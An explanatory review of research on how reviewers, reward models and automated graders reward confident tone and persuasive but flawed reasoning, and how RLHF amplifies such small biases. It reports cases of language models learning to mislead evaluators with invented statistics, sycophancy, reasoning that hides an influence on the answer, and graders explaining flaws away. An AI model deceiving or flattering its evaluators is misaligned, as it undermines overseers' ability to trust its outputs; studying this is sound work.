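The calculation assumes that the reviewer's confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers the reviewer is 80% sure of are right 80% of the time. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues were far from calibrated, since only 55% of their most confident answers were right. Someone who took their own 95% confidence at face value should have kept their answer when an adviser with 90% accuracy disagreed, but someone who knew that such answers were right only 55% of the time should have given the adviser an 88% chance of being right. The questions were deliberately tricky, though, and confidence is probably a better guide on everyday ones.

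The example also assumes that the reviewer and adviser make their mistakes independently. If they tend to get the same questions wrong, the case for deferring gets stronger. Suppose they are both wrong on 60 of the 1,000 questions instead of the 20 we would expect by chance. The adviser is then wrong alone on 40 questions and the reviewer is wrong alone on 140, so the adviser is right in 78% of their disagreements.

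The problem is more serious if the adviser chooses its answer in response to the reviewer's. On the last question in each of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI argued for whichever option the person had rejected, so its disagreement was not evidence of which answer was right. The participants could not have known this. A reviewer who trusts the adviser more because its argument looks normal would also be counting the same evidence twice, since the adviser's 90% accuracy already reflects the quality of its usual reasoning.

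### When is a reviewer biased?

In the example, a reviewer who always deferred would give up 80 correct answers and correct 180 wrong ones. But a researcher who tested only the questions the reviewer had right would find that the reviewer gave up the correct answer every time. The third experiment by Jones and colleagues also tested people only on a question they had answered correctly, the last one. A high rate of switching there shows that people can lose correct answers, but not that they had a bad rule for deciding when to switch.

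Students who had feedback and an accurate AI saw it get the first four questions right, while their own confident answers were right on only two. Deferring to it on the fifth question was quite sensible, even though it led 67% of those in conversation to the wrong answer. The clearest mistakes came in the first experiment, where an AI that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of unsure students. Such a record is no reason to defer and, if anything, suggests that the other option is right.

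Trust in the AI's record can't explain why conversations changed more minds than hints, because its record was the same in both. Arguments can be a good reason to switch if people find arguments for true answers more convincing than arguments for false ones. On the first and last questions combined, the AI persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood. Being persuaded was therefore only weak evidence that the AI was right, and many people seem to have given it too much weight.

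In the hiring experiment, participants also had a good reason to rely less on the AI after they received a personality rating that it lacked. The AI's reasoning could help them weigh education and experience, but it didn't account for the rating, so seeing that reasoning should not have made them much less willing to use the rating. Still, the agreement rates alone can't show how many of their decisions were mistakes, since the AI was sometimes right without the rating.

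These cases all involve one person and one adviser, but in a preference comparison the reviewer sees two AI answers that may contradict each other. If equally accurate models wrote them, the general accuracy of AI gives no reason to choose either one. Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure that a perimeter is 30 cm, then sees one answer that gives 30 cm without steps and another that gives 32 cm with steps. The reviewer should stay 80% sure unless the steps themselves are evidence. Choosing 32 cm as correct would be justified only if answers with such steps were right in more than four out of five disagreements with answers without them. The general reliability of AI is therefore a much weaker reason to defer to it in preference comparisons than in the experiments with a single adviser.

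## What does a reward model learn from such choices?

A reward model learns which kinds of answers reviewers tend to choose, but not why they chose them. If reviewers slightly prefer answers with visible reasoning, sound or not, training can make the finished model show such reasoning nearly every time, though this prediction relies on assumptions that real training only partly meets. The evidence that reviewers have this preference is indirect. Researchers have found that preference data and reward models favour confident answers, and one disputed experiment suggests that training on human feedback makes wrong answers more persuasive. None of these studies measured how often reviewers choose a flawed explanation over a correct answer with no explanation, or checked whether reviewers had noticed an error before they rewarded it.

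### From a 60% majority to 94% of answers

Suppose reviewers compare a correct answer with no steps to a wrong answer with a flawed explanation. The questions are too hard for them to check in the time available, and they choose the wrong answer 60% of the time. Suppose the language model currently gives a wrong answer with a flawed explanation to 20% of such questions and a correct answer with no steps to the other 80%.

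Developers rarely train a model to maximise the reward model's score alone, because it could drift into strange text that happens to score well. Instead they subtract a penalty for moving away from the old model. The penalty is a number called β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the old ones. The best possible trade-off between score and penalty has a simple form:

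new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

Here r is the answer's score, and ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same relation in reverse for direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. A preference expressed in the comparisons can therefore reach the finished model this way too.

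With β = 0.1, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% win rate corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 in favour of the flawed explanation.
2. Dividing the gap by β gives about 4.05, and exp(4.05) is about 58, so training multiplies the odds of a flawed explanation by 58.
3. The old odds were 20 to 80, or 0.25 to 1. The new odds are about 14.4 to 1.
4. The new model therefore writes a flawed explanation about 94% of the time.

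The factor of 58 is 1.5 multiplied by itself ten times, because the 60–40 majority gives odds of 1.5 and 1/β is 10. With β = 1, training would multiply the odds by 1.5 only once. The table shows how often the new model would write a flawed explanation for other majorities and other values of β, again starting from 20%:

| Comparisons won by the flawed explanation | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
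| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 51% | 21% | 23% | 27% |
| 55% | 23% | 41% | 65% |
| 60% | 27% | 65% | 94% |
| 70% | 37% | 95% | 99.9% |

A small majority preference among reviewers can become near-uniform behaviour because the training objective rewards the model for high scores, not for matching the proportions in which reviewers chose. Even if 40% of reviewers prefer the bare answer, the trained model may almost never give it. Only the penalty limits this shift, and it is weak when β is small.

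### What the calculation assumes

The example has only two kinds of answer, and every answer of a kind gets the same score. It also assumes that the reward model fits the reviewers' choices perfectly and that training reaches the theoretical optimum, whereas real training usually stops short of it. The result depends on the size of the score gap relative to β, so β = 0.1 means little by itself. The 94% is best read as an illustration of how strong the effect could be.

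The problem can be worse when scores are not equal. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but its main condition applies to any trait. Training makes a trait more common if answers with it have a higher average value of exp(r / β) than answers without it, where r is an answer's score and a smaller β means stronger training. When training is weak, this amounts to comparing average scores, but when it is strong, the few highest-scoring answers largely determine each average.

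Suppose bare answers all score 0. Nine in ten flawed explanations are clumsy and score −0.2, but the tenth is unusually convincing and scores 0.6. Flawed explanations then average −0.12, so a developer who looked only at averages would see no problem. With β = 0.1, training still raises the odds of a flawed explanation over a bare answer about 40-fold, and nearly all of the increase comes from the convincing tenth. Strong training can therefore teach a model to produce the flawed explanations that convince reviewers, even if most flawed explanations don't.

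The same paper covers best-of-N selection, in which a system writes several answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. If 20% of answers are flawed explanations and these always score higher than the rest, the system will pick one whenever at least one appears, regardless of how much higher it scores. The chance of this is 59% with four answers and 89% with ten.

Another problem, which Pan and colleagues point out, is that as training proceeds, the model produces text increasingly unlike the text the reward model was trained on, so the reward model has to extrapolate. A score gap that was accurate for the original comparisons may be much too large or too small for the answers the model writes later.

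### Random errors and a shared taste

Many reviewer mistakes do no lasting damage. Suppose attentive reviewers would choose the better answer 80% of the time, but in three comparisons out of ten they are tired and choose at random. The better answer then wins 71% of the time, and its lead in score shrinks from 1.39 to 0.90. Random choices favour each side equally often, so over many comparisons they reduce the difference between good and bad answers without reversing it.

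A taste that raters share biases every comparison in the same direction, so collecting more data won't remove it. The reward model will only estimate it more precisely. If flawed explanations win 60% of 100 comparisons, a developer can place the true rate only between about 50% and 70%, so the lead might be chance. If they win 60% of 10,000 comparisons, the range narrows to between 59% and 61%, and the developer can be confident that raters prefer the flawed explanations, even though that preference is mistaken.

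The preference doesn't have to be widely shared. If one reviewer in five always picks the answer with visible reasoning and the other four can't tell which answer is better and guess, the answer with reasoning wins 20% + 40% = 60% of comparisons. As in the example above, that 60% leads to 94%. Opposite preferences would cancel out, so a firm minority matters most when no equally firm minority prefers answers without visible reasoning.

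*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the same concern, that a reward model can absorb a bias in reviewers' preferences and training can then amplify it. It proposes an audit that looks for a specific pattern of correlation in the preference data, which random error would not produce. Checking how often reviewers disagree isn't enough, because reviewers who share a taste will often agree.

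### When the taste does no harm

Whether a preference for visible reasoning causes errors depends on whether the reasoning comes with more accurate answers. Leng and colleagues tested a Llama 3 model, before any RLHF, with and without an instruction to work step by step. It got 12% of school maths problems right when it answered directly and 55% when it wrote out steps. On common-sense questions, it got 72% and 71% right, respectively.

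Now suppose reviewers prefer answers with steps 60–40, and whether an answer is right has no effect on their choices. Training with β = 0.1 again raises the share of the model's answers that include steps from 20% to 94%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer stays the same, the share of maths problems the model solves rises from about 21% to 52%, while its score on common-sense questions barely changes. The reviewers' preference improves the maths results even though it ignores correctness, because writing the steps helps the model find the right answers.

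This benefit comes only from steps that the model writes *before* its answer, since an explanation written afterwards can't improve that answer. If reviewers reward these later explanations, the model learns to defend its answers better, whether or not they are right.

The outcome also changes if reviewers can sometimes spot a flaw. Suppose a model writes a bare correct answer 60% of the time, a sound explanation 20% of the time and a flawed one 20% of the time. If reviewers can't tell sound explanations from flawed ones and prefer either to a bare answer 60–40, training raises the share of flawed explanations from 20% to 49%. But if reviewers also prefer sound explanations to flawed ones 60–40, the flawed share falls to about 2%, and sound explanations make up almost all the rest. Training amplifies a slight preference for soundness as readily as a slight preference for visible steps. The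 danger is therefore mainly in questions where reviewers do no better than chance at telling sound reasoning from flawed, or where the model can't produce sound reasoning.

### Confident answers seem more accurate

The best evidence of a shared taste in human judgements concerns tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models a hidden instruction to sound uncertain or authoritative, or no instruction about tone. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each text, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. To estimate the true error rate, the researchers carefully marked a smaller sample themselves.

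| Tone | Texts with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

(These figures leave out texts in which the model refused to respond.)

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. The rate they reported was more than half the researchers' rate for cautious texts, but only about a tenth of it for assertive ones. The researchers' percentages fit counts of 14 errors in 57 assertive texts and 6 in 48 cautious ones, which are small enough that the assertive texts may not really have been less accurate. Hosking and colleagues also knew their hypothesis when they marked the sample, and they concede that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. But it would take a lot of bias to explain the 22-point gap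 between their error rate for assertive texts and the crowdworkers'.

This supports the second claim, that people miss errors. If crowdworkers marked no error in an assertive text, they can't have marked one and then forgiven it.

Separate groups of crowdworkers rated the texts for overall quality and for assertiveness, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues note that the cause could run either way, since good answers may sound more assured. Earlier in the study, they found that refusing a reasonable request lowered quality ratings the most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. The people who rated quality were not the people who marked the errors, so many of them may have missed the factual errors rather than forgiven them.

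### A dislike of doubt

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for a preference for confident language in preference data. They counted expressions of certainty ("I'm sure it's") and doubt ("I'm not sure, maybe it's") in the chosen and rejected texts of four public datasets that had been used to train a reward model.

Reviewers disliked expressions of doubt, which appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, they chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text. They didn't favour expressions of certainty either. These appeared in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones, and in direct comparisons reviewers chose plain statements slightly more often than emphatic ones.

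Plain statements may do well because people already read them as confident. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants relied on an AI's answer about 90% of the time when it began with "The answer is", about as often as when the AI claimed to be certain. When the AI expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer themselves about 90% of the time.

The dislike of doubt in the preference data is small, but the calculation above shows how training can amplify it. If "9% less often" means a split of about 54.5 to 45.5, the score gap is 0.18, and with β = 0.1 training would cut the odds of a hedge to about a sixth of their previous value. Zhou and colleagues found this kind of shift in finished models. Base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the versions trained with RLHF expressed certainty more often.

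A dislike of doubt is different from a liking for visible reasoning, and could even count against some kinds of it. A reasoning trace in which the model hesitates and corrects itself contains many more expressions of doubt than a tidy explanation written afterwards. Reviewers who dislike doubt would probably prefer the tidy explanation. Bhambri and colleagues found the same pattern when people rated how easy each type of reasoning was to follow. Training on this preference would also remove expressions of doubt that might warn a reader about a wrong answer.

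### What reward models score highly

Reward models show the same bias, often more strongly than the reviewers do. Zhou and colleagues had the reward model trained on those datasets score responses in different tones to questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain statements and doubt predicts that reviewers would choose the plain statement 99.7% of the time, far more often than they actually did.

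The test may account for part of this. The responses were openings such as "I think it's", and the training data probably contained few comparisons between such fragments. Answers that expressed doubt in the training data may also have been worse in other ways, so the reward model could have learned to treat doubt as a sign of a bad answer. Either way, the worked example assumed that the reward model reproduces the reviewers' taste exactly, but here the model seems to have exaggerated that taste.

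Leng and colleagues ran a cleaner test by keeping the answers identical. They took pairs from RewardBench, a standard set of better and worse answers for testing reward models, and added a line to each answer stating a random confidence score. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this line, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with high confidence (7 to 10) over the copy with low confidence (0 to 3), whether the answer was the better or the worse one in its pair. When the worse answer had a high score and the better one a low score, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than they did without the scores.

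The effect on finished models is less clear than Leng and colleagues suggest. They report that ordinary RLHF made models worse at matching their stated confidence to their accuracy. For their Llama 3 model, however, the average mismatch fell in 9 of 12 comparisons. On maths problems with written-out steps, it fell from 44 points to 26 as accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence must also have risen, from about 98.5% to 99.6%. It then claimed near-certainty about almost every answer, so its stated confidence was even less useful for deciding which answers to check.

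Leng and colleagues largely corrected the bias by training the reward model further on pairs in which good answers were rated higher with a high confidence score and bad answers were rated higher with a low one. The model then preferred low confidence scores on the bad answers, and its ranking of ordinary answers hardly changed.

### Reward models in 2026

These findings are from 2023 and 2024, and some of the reward models are now very old. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five open models in *One Bias After Another*. One was the model Zhou and colleagues had used, and the other four were at or near the top of a current leaderboard.

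For each question, the researchers compared answers introduced with "The answer is" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A good reward model should score a wrong answer higher when it expresses doubt than when it is stated confidently, since the doubt at least warns the reader. All five models scored the confident wrong answer higher. When the researchers added doubt to the correct answer only, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one dropped by an average of 22.6%. Reward models therefore still penalize doubt after several years of improvements.

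The results on length are different. For each maths problem, Fein and colleagues had a model write a wrong solution, a correct solution of similar length and a padded version of the correct solution. The old reward model preferred the padded version. Several of the newer ones penalised padding, sometimes so heavily that they scored a concise wrong solution above a padded correct one. The newer models' developers had curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that such efforts can overcorrect.

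In the worked example, the flawed explanation is much longer than the bare answer, so a reward model that penalises length might score the bare answer higher even if reviewers preferred the explanation. The experiment doesn't test this, because it compared padded solutions with "concise" ones rather than with bare answers. The concise solutions averaged 171 words, so they presumably contained working, and the padded ones averaged 477.

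Fein and colleagues also reduced some biases without retraining. They averaged the reward model's internal activations separately for answers that expressed doubt and for direct answers, then removed the component given by the difference before the model calculated its score. This reduced the bias against doubt in all five models, and a similar correction worked for length. Correction worked poorly for sycophancy and for a newly discovered bias, in which reward models favour or penalise the writing style of particular language models. The study did not test a preference for persuasive but unsound reasoning, but this seems more likely to resemble the biases that were hard to correct, since no single feature such as length or a hedge identifies it.

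### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, followed the whole process from reward to finished model to human judgement. In one kind of task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a coding problem. The researchers knew which outputs were correct for both.

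The researchers trained the question-answering model, a version of Llama 2, against two reward models. One had learned from human judgements of similar arguments, and the other from users' choices on Chatbot Arena. They had no large set of human judgements for programming. They had noticed that people check programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

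Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the passages, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| | Rise in outputs judged correct (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs judged correct, before → after |
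|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward from judged arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more outputs after training, although the models' accuracy hardly improved. Their overall error rate also rose, so they hadn't just become more willing to approve. When the reward model was trained on judged arguments, they ended up wrong more than half the time. They were still making an effort, since they used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

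Training changed the model's arguments in ways that made errors harder to see. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed the error. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. It also invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics in what looked like a quotation. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because the "statement and statistics" supported it. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the few tests evaluators wrote.

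This fits the second claim, that people accept wrong answers because they miss the error. Evaluators whose pay depends on being right have no reason to approve an answer they know is wrong. The study provides little evidence about whether people like visible reasoning itself, since the passage model gave an argument both before and after training and only how persuasive its arguments were changed.

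It is uncertain how much of this result will stand. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll review the code and argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. A commenter on *do language models really learn to mislead humans via rlhf*, a LessWrong post about the critique, reported that an AI model had found truncated inputs in the code, but the commenter had not checked this. Truncation would matter a good deal, because a reward model without the relevant part of a passage can't judge whether an argument is true and can only reward it for how it sounds.

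According to the same commenter, Wen has defended the setup as realistic. Chandna and colleagues object to the claim that this experiment showed a model misleading people under ordinary conditions, though they do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to do so. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often, as one would expect if the reward was at fault. But the comparison doesn't show whether that fault came from human weakness or from truncating the reward model's inputs.

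## Do automated graders make the same mistake?

Automated graders, the language models that developers use in place of human reviewers, also approve flawed reasoning, but often for a different reason. People can accept a wrong answer because of the steps leading to it. A model rarely does this on problems it can solve, where it more often accepts bad steps because the final answer is right. When a grader can't solve the problem, visible reasoning seems to sway it much as it sways people. Most of the evidence concerns whether graders miss errors or accept them, and very little concerns whether they prefer visible reasoning for its own sake.

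Automated graders are popular because they can judge far more answers than people can, and *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) notes that their verdicts often match human preferences closely. But a grader that has learned to agree with people may also have learned their preference for persuasive steps, which training would then amplify. A grader could also have a bias of its own, which would lead it to make mistakes that people don't.

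### Right answers with bad reasoning

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested reasoning models, which generate a long trace before they answer. The researchers took maths problems with correct worked solutions and spoiled the reasoning while keeping the answer, which gave them 1,001 flawed solutions. On the triangle question, their four kinds of flaw might look like this:

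- Missing premise: the question no longer gives the second leg, but the solution uses 12 cm anyway.
- Missing step: the solution goes from "the hypotenuse squared is 169" to 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 without taking the square root.
- Shuffled steps: the solution adds the three sides first and works out the 13 afterwards.
- Circular reasoning: the perimeter must be 30 cm because 30 cm is the only value that fits this triangle.

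Keeping the answer right removes a shortcut. A grader that just solves the problem and compares answers would approve every one of these solutions.

The models graded each solution from 0 to 3, where 3 means that it has no flaws. They also graded sound solutions with right answers and flawed solutions with wrong ones. A group of 195 people graded a smaller selection with the same scale and examples. The table shows how often each kind of solution received full marks:

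| Solution | People | AI models, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Sound steps, right answer | 83.1% | 90.5% to 96.6% |
| Flawed steps, right answer | 25.5% | 16.6% to 74.8% |
| Flawed steps, wrong answer | 19.7% | 0.1% to 2.6% |

In the last row, the models did far better than people and hardly ever gave full marks to a wrong answer, however many steps came with it. The researchers then rewrote some of the wrong solutions in the style of the originals to check whether the models had been recognising a style. They describe the results as close to perfect, which is true of Gemini 3.1 Pro (1 approval in 240) but less so of Claude Opus 4.7 (27 in 240).

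The models had trouble with the middle row. DeepSeek R1 gave full marks to 46.3% of the flawed solutions with right answers, GPT-5 to 48.4% and the older o1 to 74.8%. People gave full marks to these solutions at a rate only about 6 percentage points higher than for solutions with wrong answers. (The flaws in the two rows differ in kind, so this isn't purely an effect of the answer.) The large difference between people and models suggests that the models did not learn this tendency from human preferences. Sun, Yeo and colleagues suspect that it comes from training that rewards right answers regardless of the steps, but they didn't test this.

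The comparison also slightly favors people, because their problems all came from a set of school word problems, while the models also faced harder ones and did worse on those. People also withheld full marks from 17% of the sound solutions. The gap between the first two rows, which measures how well graders tell sound solutions from flawed ones, is 58 points for people. It is at least 69 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 73 for Claude Fable 5, but no more than about 50 for DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5.

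Approving these solutions is a mistake only if the developer wants to reward good reasoning and not just right answers.

### Missing a flaw or explaining it away

To find out how graders came to approve flawed solutions, the researchers had another language model read each grader's trace, or a summary where the developer hides the trace. It sorted the traces into three behaviours:

- Blind endorsement: the grader misses the flaw.
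- Forced rationalisation: the grader mentions something odd, then invents a reason to accept it.
- Strict rejection: the grader identifies the flaw and lowers the grade.

Forced rationalisation is the closest machine counterpart to the third claim, that people back an error they have noticed. One example problem asks how far apart a cyclist's two stops are on a 60-mile trip, if the first is after 20 miles and the second is 15 miles before the end. The solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then gives the answer as 25. DeepSeek R1 wrote in its trace that the solution never mentions the 15 miles, supposed that the student had used the number "internally", and gave full marks.

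The researchers labelled 100 traces by hand and found 65 rejections, 23 blind endorsements and 12 forced rationalisations, in which the grader explained the flaw away. Forced rationalisations made up about a third of the 35 traces in which the grader failed to reject the solution, but with a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 51%.

The results for the full dataset depend on the labelling model, which agreed with the human labels 75% of the time on the three behaviours and 73% of the time on whether the grader had first solved the problem itself. The model correctly labelled 9 of the 12 forced rationalisations but mislabelled 22 of the other 88 traces. If it labelled many of those 22 as forced rationalisations, the full results would overstate how often graders explain flaws away.

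The boundary between the categories is blurry too. The paper's main example of blind endorsement is a GPT-5.4 trace that contains a description of the student's work as "in a somewhat scrambled order" but concludes that there is no real flaw, so the disorder was hardly missed. "Forced rationalisation" also seems a harsh name for the cyclist example, because a human teacher might reasonably assume that the student did 40 − 15 mentally. Still, the scale had a grade of 2 for minor errors, and DeepSeek R1 didn't use it.

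A trace may not reveal everything that affected the verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* reports that graders rarely mention the cues that change their verdicts, even when the change is large. Sun, Yeo and colleagues therefore also looked inside three open models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether a solution's reasoning was sound:

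| Flaw | Flagged by the models | Detected by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 88% to 100% | 96% to 98% |
| Missing premise | 63% to 73% | 66% to 78% |
| Missing step | 14% to 41% | 57% to 70% |
| Shuffled steps | 17% to 50% | 84% to 93% |

When steps were shuffled, the models' activations contained a clear sign of the flaw, but it mostly didn't affect the verdict. This resembles a person noticing an error and approving it anyway, although a probe can pick up information that the model never uses. The probe may also have learned to recognise text in an odd order rather than invalid reasoning. When premises were missing, the probe did hardly better than the models, so in those cases the models seem more likely to have missed the flaw altogether.

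People and models both have trouble noticing missing steps. The human graders in this study did little better than chance on them, and omissions were the hardest errors for both people and the model in the moral scenarios by Park and colleagues. The grading instructions may partly explain the models' trouble, since they warn against logical leaps but none of their six examples contains one. The instructions are less likely to explain mistakes on shuffled steps, because one example has shuffled steps and gets a 1.

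### How much the answer matters

The researchers next took flawed solutions that four open models had approved and added 1 to the final answer, which made it wrong. Between 50% and 87% of the approvals turned into rejections, depending on the model. They got similar results when they left the text unchanged and replaced only the model's internal activations for the answer.

This shows that the answer strongly affects the verdict. It doesn't show that a right answer hides flaws the grader would otherwise see, because a grader should reject a wrong answer whether or not it has found the bad step. In one published example, the grader first approved an algebra solution made up of empty jargon. After the change, it rejected the solution because of a wrong coefficient, not because of the jargon.

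In the remaining cases, the models kept approving solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. This is closer to the human mistake of accepting a wrong answer that comes with steps. However, the researchers picked solutions that had already fooled the same models, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models make this mistake in general.

### Graders that score every step

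Process reward models should be harder to fool because they score each step. In tests by Sun, Yeo and colleagues, the best-performing one, a Qwen model, flagged 94% of flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 68% of flawed solutions with right answers.

One possible cause is how developers label the training data. To avoid paying people to check every step, they often have a language model continue the solution many times from each step and count how often it reaches the right answer. If a solution claims that the square root of 169 is 14, a strong model may correct the error as it continues and still reach the right answer, 30 cm, so the false step gets a good label. The labels become less reliable as the model gets better at repairing mistakes.

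Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, blame a different feature of the data. Even a wrong solution consists mostly of correct steps. In answer B from the triangle example, three of the four steps are correct. In PRM800K, a widely used set of human step labels, 73.1% of steps are correct, but only 14.2% of complete solutions are. A reward model that labeled every step correct would match most of the human labels, and ordinary training does little to discourage it from doing so.

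They propose a correction called PRISM, which uses pairs of next steps for the same partial solution, one right and one wrong, and trains the reward model to score the right one higher. This applies the Bradley-Terry approach to single steps. To get more wrong steps without new human labels, they take a later step from the same solution and offer it too early. In the triangle example, "5 + 12 + 13 = 30" would be a wrong next step for a solution that has just reached 169. Training starts with easy pairs and moves on to harder ones.

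The table compares how often each grader gives credit to right and wrong steps on PRMBench, a set of test problems:

| Grader | Right steps credited | Wrong steps credited | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen process reward model | 95.4% | 69.3% | 26 |
| The same model after PRISM | 87.3% | 47.1% | 40 |
| ThinkPRM | 83.3% | 49.1% | 34 |
| GenPRM | 52.3% | 26.1% | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 41.8% | 41 |

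PRISM cut the false-positive rate, the share of wrong steps that received credit, from 69.3% to 47.1%, but the share of right steps rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. The model became stricter and also better at telling right steps from wrong ones. But GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, does about as well by this measure.

These results also give some reason to doubt the explanation. Agrawal and colleagues write that existing models consistently credit too many steps, but GenPRM rejects nearly half of the correct ones. They also retrained the Qwen model on the same kind of matched pairs, with as many wrong steps as right ones, but had it score each step separately. Its false-positive rate fell only to about 67%, versus about 62% with comparisons. So imbalance may not be the main cause, although the retraining may have been too short to undo its effects.

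The gains also vary with the test. In ProcessBench, the task is to find the first faulty step in a solution. The combined score for catching errors and leaving sound solutions alone rose by 0.6 points on the easiest of four sets and fell slightly on the other three. Using PRISM as the reward when training a small language model raised the model's accuracy on school maths problems from 31.2% to 42.5%. On five harder sets, accuracy rose on two, stayed the same on one and fell slightly on two.

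### Why false approvals matter more

A rejected right answer costs less than an approved wrong one, according to Agrawal and colleagues, because the system can generate another answer. Suppose a system writes many answers and picks one that the reward model approves. With enough answers, the chance that the pick is right approaches:

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the share of generated answers that are right, a is the share of right answers that the reward model approves, and b is the share of wrong answers that it approves. If b is zero, the pick will always be right, even if the reward model rejects most of the right answers. If b is above zero, generating more answers cannot raise the result past this limit.

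Suppose 30% of the answers are right and the step-level rates in the table apply to whole answers. The limit is then 37% with the original reward model and 44% after PRISM. If PRISM had lowered false approvals without rejecting more right steps, the limit would have been 46%. So as long as any false approvals remain, false rejections do some lasting harm, rather than only slowing the search as Agrawal and colleagues suggest.

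### Rewarding answers that hide an influence

While the failures so far concern sound reasoning, Chua and Evans (2025) studied faithful reasoning in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* They added a cue to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours option B, and picked out cases where the cue made a model switch to B. They ran the model ten times on each question to look for one response that admitted the professor's influence and one that argued for B without mentioning it.

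GPT-4o then acted as a reward model and scored each response from 0 to 10 for how well it followed instructions. When the scores differed, the response that hid the influence scored higher 63% to 71% of the time, depending on which model had written the responses. Both responses gave the same final answer, usually a wrong one, so a reward based on the answer alone would have been the same for both.

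This result doesn't show that GPT-4o prefers unsound reasoning. "The professor chose B, so I'll go with B" is an honest but poor argument, and the other response may give a false argument that sounds better. A reward model can't determine from the text which response is faithful, and it may well score the honest one lower for sounding unsure, much as reviewers tend to reject hedged answers.

Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o just preferred shorter responses. When Chua and Evans picked the shorter response each time, they got the one that hid the influence in 69% to 82% of cases. Some of the cues also came with an instruction not to be biased by them, so admitting the influence meant admitting to breaking that instruction. But GPT-4o showed the same preference when the cues came without such an instruction. GPT-4o was also only a stand-in for the reward models that developers use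 in training, because those are rarely public.

### Do stronger graders do better?

Stronger graders seem harder to fool with a weak argument. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that the mere presence of fluent reasoning easily sways weak graders, which then often overrate wrong answers. People showed the same pattern in the trivia experiment by Kim and colleagues. Strong graders use the reasoning more selectively, but high-quality misleading reasoning can still fool them. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues, 2024) found that explanations written to defend wrong answers made those answers more convincing to people and to two of three model evaluators.

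Newer models aren't always better at spotting bad reasoning behind a right answer. In the first version of their paper, Sun, Yeo and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 caught 47.9% of these flawed solutions, while the older GPT-5 caught 52.5%. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught about 83% and 79%. The researchers suggest that some developers may already have found ways to improve this skill. They also tested GPT-6 Astra but do not list it among the models that stand out.

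Being good at solving problems can make grading worse. People took less time to grade a solution than to solve a problem, whereas the models generated more text when they graded a flawed solution than when they solved a problem. Many of the graders worked out the answer, found that it matched the one in the solution and did not check the steps. This habit helps a grader catch wrong answers in school maths, but not on open-ended questions, where the grader has no answer of its own to compare and has to rely on the argument.

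## What makes reviewers less easily swayed?

Reviewers seem to resist wrong answers best when they can easily check them against something other than the model's argument. Showing reviewers arguments for both sides also seems to help when the model is wrong, but it can make them doubt right answers. Most of the evidence comes from people who judged one answer at a time, and it concerns the second claim, that people accept wrong answers because they miss the error.

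### Good scores without good judgement

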